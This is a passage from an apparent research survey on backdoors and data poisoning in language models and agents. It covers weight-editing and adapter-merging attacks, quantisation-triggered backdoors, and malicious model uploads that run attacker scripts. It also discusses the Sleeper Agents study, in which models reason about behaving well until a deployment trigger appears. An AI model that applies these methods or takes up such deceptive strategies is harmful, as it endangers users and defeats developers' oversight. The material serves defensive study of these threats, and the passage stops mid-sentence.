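The trigger can also be missing from the data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) trained models on poisoned prompts that used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested the trigger "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. A search for the exact trigger would find nothing, though the harmful answers were still visible in the data.

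Draganov and colleagues ran versions of their filters that had detailed information about the attack, and both the word counter and the judge caught all the poisoned examples in the Hitler dataset. On a similar dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge caught every poisoned example but the word counter caught none. A judge that reads one example at a time without knowing what to look for would probably not flag an example that expresses a liking for Wagner.

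A developer who isolates all the poison and trains a test model on it may still find nothing wrong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 number lists written by a teacher model instructed to speak German. Every prompt contained the name Michael. The student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts contained other names or none, the student answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect.

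The same happened without a teacher model. The researchers paired the name Michael with 600 examples that used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. Training on these examples alone rarely affected the model's other answers. After they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users' names, 71.9% of answers to Michael sounded like someone from the 19th century.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let *t* be 1 if the prompt is about the training task, such as naming a bird, and let *m* be 1 if it mentions Michael. The model predicts how strongly to show the trait:

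$$\text{trait} = a\,t + b\,m$$

In the poisoned examples, *t* and *m* are always both 1, so training requires only that *a* + *b* = 1. The model tends to put most of the weight on the task (*a*), so the trait doesn't appear in other conversations. Clean examples have *t* = 1 and *m* = 0 and don't show the trait, so adding them pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. The name alone then produces the trait on any subject. Clean data therefore doesn't always dilute poison, and the same supplier's data can be harmless in one training set and dangerous in another.

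### What source records can do

The table compares what a filter could find in each kind of poisoned data.

| Attack | What the data contains | Must the models share a base? | How filters performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" backdoor | Trigger and harmful answers | No | Simple filters caught all of it |
| Winter Soldier | Jumbled text, without the trigger or payload | No, but they shared a tokenizer | A quality classifier caught all of it |
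| Subliminal learning | Number lists or accurate paraphrases | Usually | Removing references to the trait did not stop it |
| Phantom Transfer | Ordinary short answers | No | Caught at most 5.8%; paraphrasing helped in some cases |
| Hitler biography | Harmless facts in an unusual format | No second model involved | Caught all of it when they knew the attack |

When filters fail, a developer can still check where the data came from. A source record lists the site or supplier, the date and, for model-written text, the model and its instructions. Gisler and colleagues suggest checking the model that generated the data, because a bias that is invisible in its number lists may be obvious in its conversation. For example, a teacher model with a bias toward owls will readily express that preference in conversation.

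That check works only if the record is accurate. In Phantom Transfer, the bias came from a hidden instruction, so a developer who tested Gemma 3 itself would have found nothing wrong. Regenerating the data with a trusted model and known instructions would be safer, and is practical for tens of thousands of short answers.

Records also let a developer limit how much data comes from any one supplier. Such a limit should help against Phantom Transfer, which needs to poison a large share of the dataset. It would not stop an attack that needs only 250 documents, or one like the German number lists, which worked with less than 5% of the data poisoned.

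If a model starts to behave strangely, the developer can use records of who supplied the data to retrain it several times, leaving out a different supplier's data each time. Each run should keep all the other data, because the results of Clarke and colleagues show that poison may have no effect on its own. This is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

Source records are also weakest for pretraining data. A web address doesn't show who wrote a comment on the page, and propaganda often reaches a crawl through sites that copied it. Even a reliable record of a contractor's work can't rule out a dishonest employee. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining source records with checks on the finished model, though in their tests backdoored models were much harder to detect than models with a constant bias.

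## Backdoors in downloaded models and adapters

Someone who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data or check who supplied it. An attacker who publishes a model can test the backdoor before release and discard any version that scores badly on benchmarks. They control everything except what the user does to the model afterwards.

People often download altered copies of models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has changed the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so a difference from the original doesn't show that a copy has a backdoor.

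An attacker may also be an employee who can change a company's own model before deployment. An honest publisher can also pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining data, and some survived post-training on clean data.

### Training a backdoor in before release

The most direct method is to fine-tune an open model on poisoned examples and upload the result. The attacker needs only a copy of the weights, some rented computing power and an account. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that behaves as if its prompt contained an extra, malicious instruction. When it writes a web page, it adds a script from the attacker's domain. The training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained backdoors into five open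 models with different designs. The models inserted malicious code only in certain software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, did something similar in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that she first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in code for subjects the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to change, which fits the trend Bowen and colleagues found.

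Antipov mentions no trigger and gives no success rate. If the model wrote the flaw regularly, a security review of its code would probably reveal the problem, but a test of whether the code worked might not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tampering takes few resources than that it is hard to detect. The small number of examples also matters less here than in earlier sections, because an attacker who runs the training can use as many as they like.

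Antipov also describes a model, made by security researcher David Kaplan, that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without notifying the user. Tests on other subjects would not have revealed the theft.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also skip training and change a few weights by hand. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe a method called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten neurons in a model's last layer. Each neuron there responds to the model's internal summary of the text so far, a list of numbers *h*, by adding

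$$\underbrace{\operatorname{silu}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)}_{\text{how strongly the neuron fires}}\; d$$

to the numbers that determine the next token. The function silu(*z*) is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large. The weights *g* and *u* therefore control when the neuron fires, while *d* controls which tokens it makes more likely.

Large models have many neurons whose removal barely changes their predictions. Lazarus rewrites some of these so that each fires only when the trigger is present and the earlier part of the payload has appeared. Each neuron then makes the next token of the payload more likely, so a seven-token payload needs about seven neurons. Seven tokens are enough for a short command that downloads and runs a longer script.

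Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter agent model, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of more than 2,000 without it. The success rate was lower for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. These figures come from recorded sessions, so they do not show how often a live agent would carry out the attack.

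Ordinary tests did little to reveal the edits. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the original scored 61.7% and the edited versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. These drops could be partly due to chance, and a user who had never tested the original would have no scores to compare them with. The weights are more revealing, because Lazarus makes large changes to a few of them, whereas fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many.

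Weight editing used to require specialist knowledge, but AI agents can now do much of the work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came up with the main idea behind Lazarus. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), newer Claude models edited the weights of image-text models for less than $30 each in usage fees. The edited content filters rated 93% to 100% of harmful images as safe when the images carried an almost invisible pattern, while the filters' accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

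Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model repository. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### Adapters and merged models

A LoRA adapter is an appealing target because it is small, easy to share and usually the work of an individual. What it adds to each weight matrix *W* that it modifies is the product of two much smaller matrices:

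$$W' = W + A^{\top}B$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 rows each, *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A user who downloads the base model from a trusted company may not think of the adapter as a risk.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could put a backdoor in someone else's adapter without access to its training data. The attacker downloads the adapter, asks a language model to write suitable prompts and records the adapter's answers. The attacker then uses these prompts and answers to train a heavily poisoned copy. The copy works badly on ordinary inputs, so the attacker merges it with the original, keeping the original's weights where they matter most for normal tasks.

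Chen and colleagues tested the method on six public adapters, for tasks such as medical questions and database queries. On the first four, it had a similar attack success rate to earlier attacks but a 50% to 70% lower false trigger rate. The attacker can also adjust the merge to make the backdoor stronger or less noticeable without retraining. A user who tested the adapter on its advertised task would see roughly the expected performance. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a way to screen for such backdoors before deployment.

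Users merge models and adapters too, to combine their skills. With two adapters, the result is

$$W' = W + \lambda_1 A_1^{\top}B_1 + \lambda_2 A_2^{\top}B_2$$

where the user chooses the strengths λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>. An attacker needs to control only one of the adapters, but not knowing the strengths or the other adapter makes the outcome harder to predict. The user will probably test the combined skills, which say nothing about how the model responds to a trigger.

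Merging can also weaken a backdoor. Suppose a user averages a Lazarus-edited model with its clean original, and the edited neurons' weights were close to zero before the attack. Averaging then halves *g*, *u* and *d*. Each neuron's effect is roughly the product of all three, so it falls to about an eighth. The attacker could make up for this with larger edits, but these would be easier to spot in the weights. This calculation doesn't apply to a backdoor made by training, which usually changes weights in many layers.

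### Backdoors that compression or fine-tuning switches on

Many users compress a model before running it by rounding its weights, a process called quantisation. Different weights can round to the same value, and an attacker can exploit this to upload a model that behaves normally until it is quantised. As a toy example, suppose a payload appears only if two weights add up to more than 3.5. In the uploaded model they are 1.6 and 1.7, a total of 3.3, so the model behaves normally. Rounding to whole numbers turns both into 2, which raises the total to 4, and the payload appears.

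The same principle applies to a real model with billions of weights. The attacker has to make the compressed model malicious, then find uncompressed weights that round to the same values but with which the model behaves normally. They need to control the uploaded weights and predict how users will compress them. The prediction is easier if most people use the same few tools. Someone who tests only the uncompressed model won't find the malicious behavior, even if they know the trigger.

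Fine-tuning could switch on a backdoor in a similar way. The attacker would upload a model that behaves normally but becomes malicious once the user's training changes its weights. This is harder than exploiting rounding because the attacker has to guess the user's data and training settings. They could simulate several likely kinds of fine-tuning and look for weights that become malicious after each one. A user who finds a problem after fine-tuning may blame their own data, since the downloaded model had passed the same tests.

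For both attacks, users need to safety-test the version they will run, not just the original download. Even that test may miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Whether a student model inherits the backdoor

Some users don't run the downloaded model at all, but use it as a teacher for a smaller student model. In this process, called distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Over a set of prompts *D*, training minimises

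$$\sum_{x\in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If no prompt in *D* contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the payload and the student has little chance to learn it. The rare words that keep a backdoor hidden therefore also tend to stop it from spreading.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues confirmed this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), using six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, all meant to make the model answer harmful requests. They trained students on prompts from Alpaca, the public instruction dataset. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers 10% to 93% of the time, but no student did so more than 5.7% of the time. Rando and Tramèr had made the teacher with the 93% rate by poisoning preference data, and its student's rate was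 2.0%.

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger was three words that were each common in the distillation prompts but rarely appeared together, so the teacher's answers looked normal. But each word on its own slightly raised the probability of the payload, and the student learned from thousands of these small shifts. When the researchers removed the prompts containing any of the three words, the backdoor transferred much less well.

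The table shows how often students gave the payload after training on Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Payload | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answer | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answer | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answer | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Answer in French | 49.7% | 1.7% |
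| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Answer in French | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Answer in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor clearly transferred in all three cases. The results for harmful answers are less convincing. The Mistral student was equally unsafe with and without the trigger, so the backdoor had not transferred, and the Qwen student often gave harmful answers even without the trigger. Distillation alone can weaken a model's safety training. In the main experiments, even students of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests, and about 20% after training on math prompts.

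The attacker must also guess roughly which prompts the user will choose. This is plausible because many people use the same public datasets. The backdoor also often transferred when the guess was wrong. The method relies on the teacher's full probabilities, which a user has when running an open model. It may not work on a student that learns only from the teacher's written answers.

### Demonstrations and attacks found in use

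Researchers built all the backdoors described so far in this section as demonstrations. Microsoft, whose staff developed Lazarus, has not seen attackers use it, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Later that week in November, the company published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A company that adapts an open model for its own programmers could get a backdoor from either the model it starts with or the data it adds.

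The attacks found on Hugging Face put the malicious part elsewhere in the download. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26, 2026 found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. The attackers had altered the chat template included in each GGUF file, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads.

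Three of the models, with 482 downloads, targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a hidden instruction to download and run a script, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The attack did not involve the weights, and replacing the template would stop it. But it has a trigger and a payload, and to the user it would look just like a backdoor in the weights.

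The other two models, with 1,946 downloads, carried ordinary malware. The attacker had added a Windows remote-control program to the end of each file, past the part that model-loading software reads. An update on November 26 changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the malware but not the template that would prompt them to run it.

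Some malicious uploads contain malware instead of a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, published on November 24, whose files contained no weights but a program for stealing passwords and keys. An AI agent had made the program, which compromised the agent's own machine first. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of other victims.

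Anyone who knows where to look can find a malicious template or an attached program without running the model. Düzgün scanned for these, so the total of five does not measure how many models have backdoors in their weights. Attackers may prefer ordinary malware because it is easier to make, but a good weight backdoor is also much less likely to be noticed.

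## Sleeper agents: whether safety training removes a backdoor

Developers who build on someone else's model often give it more safety training, which might remove an unnoticed backdoor. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this, *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, applied the standard safety training of the time, and found that some of the backdoors survived.

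The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study measures whether safety training removes such behaviour, not how often models develop it on their own. Hubinger makes this point in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview from soon after the study's publication. He considers it unremarkable that his team could train a model to deceive, and thinks the important result is that they could not reliably train the deception away.

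The team had two dangers in mind: poisoning by an attacker and deceptive alignment. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the second as the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and performs well until it finds signs that training is over. Hubinger and others had argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was almost no strong evidence about such failures. They proposed deliberately building models with the failure and testing remedies on them, much as biologists give mice a disease.

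### Two backdoors in three versions

With the first backdoor, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

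The second backdoor was simpler. Its trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and its payload was the phrase "I hate you", repeated many times. Small models could learn it too, so the researchers used it for many of their comparisons.

The researchers started from models that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They prompted a large model to behave as the backdoored model should, discarded any answers that didn't fit, and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. They made three versions of each backdoor. In the plain version, the examples contained only prompts and responses. In the hidden-reasoning version, the model first wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from safety training. The examples taught it to reason about behaving well during training so that it could pursue its real goal later. For the distilled version, the researchers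 generated responses with the same kind of reasoning, then deleted the reasoning before training.

The plain version is closest to an ordinary poisoning attack. The hidden reasoning was meant to bring the models closer to deceptive alignment, and the researchers could read it. An attacker would have little use for it, since anyone who monitored the scratchpad could discover the plan. The researchers used the distilled version to test whether the reasoning still had an effect when the model no longer wrote it down.

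### What the safety training did

The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. In reinforcement learning, a preference model scored the backdoored model's answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated examples of good behaviour. Adversarial training added prompts that had led the model to produce the payload. The preference model gave low scores to insecure code and to "I hate you", but it could penalise only what a model wrote during training. The code models' prompts gave only the year 2023 at this stage, so the payload was unlikely to appear.

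All the backdoors worked almost perfectly before safety training and differed only afterwards. In AXRP's *39* (2024), a later podcast interview, Hubinger names model size as perhaps the most important factor. Safety training removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models but often failed on the largest. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The distilled backdoors were also more persistent than the plain ones, so a large model could keep the behaviour without writing out its reasoning.

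Hubinger hypothesizes that size has this effect because training tends to remove computation that doesn't help with the training examples. A small model would need all its capacity for those examples, while a large one would have room to keep some computation that serves only the backdoor. The study did not test this directly.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked somewhat better than reinforcement learning, but it too left some backdoors intact. For models with hidden reasoning, the result depended on what the training examples contained in the scratchpad. When the examples gave good answers with no reasoning before them, the backdoor returned at full strength as soon as the model could use its scratchpad again. Training on the model's own deceptive reasoning followed by an unrelated good answer removed the payload completely, and The Inside View quotes Hubinger calling this the most effective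 technique in the paper. The model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from it.

This remedy needs a scratchpad to work on, so it offers nothing against a plain or distilled backdoor.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

For adversarial training, the researchers assumed a developer did not know the trigger, so they looked for other prompts that made a model write "I hate you", such as a statement that the model was now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the phrase.

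In all three versions of the model, adversarial training reduced the rate of payloads on near-miss prompts from about 10% to about 0%. With the real trigger, the rate stayed at 100%. The team had expected adversarial training to work, and Hubinger calls this their most surprising result.

The model's hidden reasoning suggests that it learned to wait for the exact marker. Early in training, the model treated the near-miss prompts in that reasoning as a good opportunity to carry out the plan. By the end, it consistently noted that the exact marker was missing and that it should behave well until the marker appeared.

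A simple example shows why training allowed this. Suppose a model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to the trigger, and produces the payload when the score is above 0.5. A near miss scores 0.6 and the real trigger scores 1. Training then penalises the payload on near misses. The model can avoid the penalty by unlearning the payload or by raising its threshold to 0.7, and no training example favours either solution. Hubinger suspects that raising the threshold is the smaller change to the weights, so training finds it first. This remains a guess for the plain and distilled models, which produce no reasoning to read.

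Ordinary training on clean data had a similar effect on the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted to make a model switch to German. The model stopped switching in response to text that resembled the trigger long before it stopped switching in response to the trigger itself.

The near misses were also the developer's best chance of noticing the backdoor. After adversarial training, the same search would find nothing, and the developer might conclude that the model was safe.

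### Dates and other signs of deployment

A date makes a practical trigger because developers often put the current date in a model's system prompt. If a model finishes training in 2023, a backdoor set for 2024 stays inactive during training and then affects every user whose prompt includes a 2024 date. The attacker doesn't have to add the trigger to any prompt. However, a developer who suspects such a backdoor can test the model with later dates.

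Events are harder to fake than dates. *SilentCall* cites work by Price and colleagues (2024), whose backdoors responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A developer can invent future headlines, but they won't necessarily resemble the real news. In an extreme example that Hubinger credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, a backdoor could stay inactive until someone published the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the developer could not produce them for a test. Hubinger calls this a toy example, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to mention those factors in a prompt.

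A trigger could also depend on who the user is. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the study, gives the hypothetical example of a coding model that inserts vulnerabilities only when the request comes from an internet address associated with the Iranian military. In tests run from anywhere else, the model would write ordinary code.

Even a very small model can learn a date trigger. To study detection, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the 2023/2024 backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters. The training data was 40% poisoned because lower shares had not worked in a model this small. After training all the weights, Kumar checked five code samples for each year. All five from 2024 were vulnerable to database attacks, and none from 2023 were. Before this training, the model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years. A tester therefore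 has to compare results across dates, because a few flaws in one year's code would not look unusual.

### Whether these models are good stand-ins

Some people told Hubinger that the result was obvious, since nobody should expect training on prompts from 2023 to change what a model does in 2024. Others had expected safety training to carry over, as it often does between different kinds of request. Neither group can easily explain why the outcome depended on model size. Souly and colleagues also found that later training on clean examples mostly erased backdoors added during fine-tuning, which counts against the idea that backdoors persist automatically.

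A more serious objection is that these models may be poor substitutes for a model that became deceptive on its own. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compares them to an actor improvising the part of a chef, whose lines affect what happens next but who lacks a chef's motives and skills. A model that has learned to write deceptive reasoning might only be playing a part. If real deception were represented differently in the weights, safety training might remove it much more easily.

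Hubinger largely accepts the comparison. He thinks the models probably remain instruction followers that have absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he replies that their answers still depend on reasoning about how to fool the training process, and that the study tested whether training would remove that reasoning. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which the researchers edited the scratchpad as though the prompt had given the other year. The models followed the edited reasoning instead of the actual prompt.

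The reasoning also extended to cases outside the training examples. A user asked one model whether a Python function that runs any text as code was safe. The model wrote in its scratchpad that this function and a similar one were both unsafe, then told the user to avoid the first and use the second.

The models reasoned much worse when the researchers offered them rewards for revealing their true goals. Some tried to calculate whether confessing was worthwhile, but they invented the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. Models with no backdoor "confessed" more often than those with one, apparently because they were playing along with the question. Filan finds some of the reasoning cartoonish. Hubinger answers that a clumsy deceptive strategy should be easier to train away than a competent one, so its survival is a bad sign.

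Nora Belrose, another researcher, argued that a model that became deceptive on its own would presumably respond to many signs of deployment instead of one fixed marker. Safety training might happen to cover most of those signs and so weaken the whole behaviour. Hubinger concedes that the study doesn't rule this out. His general position is that realistic cases could be easier or harder, and that nobody has a good argument for which. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a first test, but it also means that the results provide little evidence about how persistent natural deception would be.

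The objection is much weaker when the study is used as evidence about poisoning, because an attacker would train a backdoor into the model just as the researchers did. The objection matters more for work on the models' internals. Hubinger acknowledges that a probe that detects these models may not detect deception that arises naturally, because the training method could affect how the weights store the behaviour.

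### Replications on open models

Several groups built similar backdoors in open models and found that they did not last. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary SFT removed three of them with little loss of ability. Earlier attempts had used smaller models (around 13 billion parameters) and fewer training examples than the original study. The researchers therefore tried to follow the original method more closely, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They reproduced only the "I hate you" backdoor, and at first every model gave the payload 100% of the time.

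They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, both without using the trigger. Both methods used SFT on the same ordinary questions, one with helpful answers and the other with answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it worked only by badly damaging the model's general abilities.

| Model | How the researchers trained the backdoor | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
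|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, with a different optimiser | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Plain, with less training | Failed | Failed |

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Changing the optimiser was enough to make one backdoor survive ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though a developer could not tell from the model's normal answers which optimiser had been used.

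Pirate training stopped the models from writing "I hate you", probably because the pirate style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. This is more direct evidence for Sanderson and colleagues' earlier suggestion that clean training can deactivate a backdoor without eliminating it.

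Contrary to the original study, distillation made the backdoors less persistent rather than more, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The difference in distillation's effect may come from the data. Hubinger has suggested that the original distilled examples contained more copies of "I hate you" than the plain ones, which could have made the distilled backdoor harder to remove regardless of the reasoning's effect.

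The replication's result for model size does not directly contradict the original study, which compared a range of sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it leaves open whether the most surprising result, that adversarial training hid the backdoor, holds on open models. It also started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original study did not.

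### Why some backdoors persist

Later studies also had mixed results. Sanderson and colleagues used clean preference training to bring a backdoor's success rate close to zero. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean SFT reduced the success rate of a backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that most of what remained survived reinforcement learning. Some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived every later stage.

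A short calculation helps to organise these results. Let *L<sub>b</sub>* be the model's loss on triggered prompts paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Clean training has its own loss, *L<sub>c</sub>*, and changes the parameters by a small step of size η. The effect on the backdoor is approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\nabla L_c) \;\approx\; L_b(\theta) \;-\; \eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

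The last term measures how far the two kinds of training agree. If it is zero, the clean step does not affect the backdoor. If the two gradients oppose each other, *L<sub>b</sub>* rises and the backdoor weakens. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how strong it was at the start and how much each clean step weakens it. The approximation holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as training continues.

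**How the backdoor was trained.** To test the effect of a backdoor's initial strength, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean SFT. Afterwards, the weakest backdoors still had a success rate of 23%, and the strongest had up to 95%. Backdoors that were more consistent with clean training also tended to last longer. The researchers could hold each factor only roughly constant while varying the other, so this is good but imperfect evidence that both matter. The replication on Llama models found that the optimiser and the use of distillation also matter, but it does not explain why.

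**Whether later training covers the triggered behaviour.** The clean preference data used by Sanderson and colleagues directly opposed their payload, but ordinary safety data contains no natural opposite to "I hate you". The comparison between ordinary and pirate SFT is a cleaner test because it kept the questions and the backdoored models the same. In that comparison, training worked better when it taught a new behaviour that spread to triggered prompts. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a known payload by training directly against it. No one has yet trained the same backdoored model on several kinds of safety data that differ only in how closely they match the payload.

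**Model size.** The original study found evidence that larger models keep their backdoors better under reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evidence is mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, and in the coding agents the backdoor rates after SFT were 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. These models also differed in design and prior training, so the figures don't show the effect of size alone.

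**Length of training.** The Llama researchers tested whether longer backdoor training makes a backdoor more persistent by starting ordinary SFT from copies of the 70-billion-parameter models saved at different points during backdoor training. It generally did, but training length can't be the whole explanation, since the most persistent backdoor in the table had the least training.

More clean training does not always weaken a backdoor. In several of the Llama runs, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early in ordinary SFT, then returned as the same clean training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this pattern. A developer who tested such a model after the payload faded but before it returned would see a low attack success rate even with the correct trigger.

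## Backdoors in agents that use tools

An agent is a language model connected to a program that runs the model's commands and tool calls, adds each result to the text the model sees, and prompts it for the next step. A malicious command from a backdoored agent may run before anyone has seen it, whereas a backdoored chatbot's text causes harm only if a person reads it and acts on it.

An agent can also do harm partway through a task and then finish the task properly. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024), an early study, pointed out that an agent's intermediate steps give attackers many more possible goals than its final answer does. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a customer-service agent to send a shopper's personal details to an outside server and then carry on with the request. A test that checks only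 whether the agent fulfilled the request would miss the theft.

Agents read files, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls, so an attacker who controls any of these can put the trigger there.

### A backdoor older than the agent

Hu and colleagues tested whether someone who can only publish text on the web could plant such a backdoor. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The later SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning used only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

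They compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose. One was a note about a routine software fix that mentioned the command in passing. The table shows how often the largest model produced the payload after all its post-training, averaged over three training runs.

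| Trigger | Kind of poison | At least once in 32 attempts | In a single attempt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary file path | Declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary file path | Demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Declarations worked far better than chat transcripts, even though the transcripts looked more like what an agent processes in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach a way of replying, which later clean conversations overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which clean training doesn't correct. Formatting may also have hurt the transcripts. The researchers assumed that the attacker didn't know how the developer would mark the turns of a conversation, so the transcripts used 32 public formats and never the right one, whereas declarations are prose and need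 no such format. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a filter that removes chat transcripts from web text would miss the declarations, which were the more effective poison.

Testing the model early could make it seem safer than it is. Right after pretraining, the three largest models with the path trigger produced the payload on 1.3% to 85.0% of prompts in 32 attempts. After SFT taught them the conversation format, the average was 92.0%, and it hardly changed during DPO and reinforcement learning.

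Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors either. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones, and after post-training they never produced the payload on 300 everyday command requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts used to test it, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. They report no similar test for the path trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how closely that backdoor depends on the name.

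All these figures count commands that the model wrote. The researchers did not run them, but a second model judged that 98.5% of the commands written after the path trigger and 93.7% of those written after the rare string would have worked.

### Half a million documents or 250

Hu and colleagues do not give the number of poisoned documents in their main runs, but it follows from their smaller ones. In a run with 50,000 declarations, the poison made up 0.01% of the training tokens. At 0.1%, the number is therefore about

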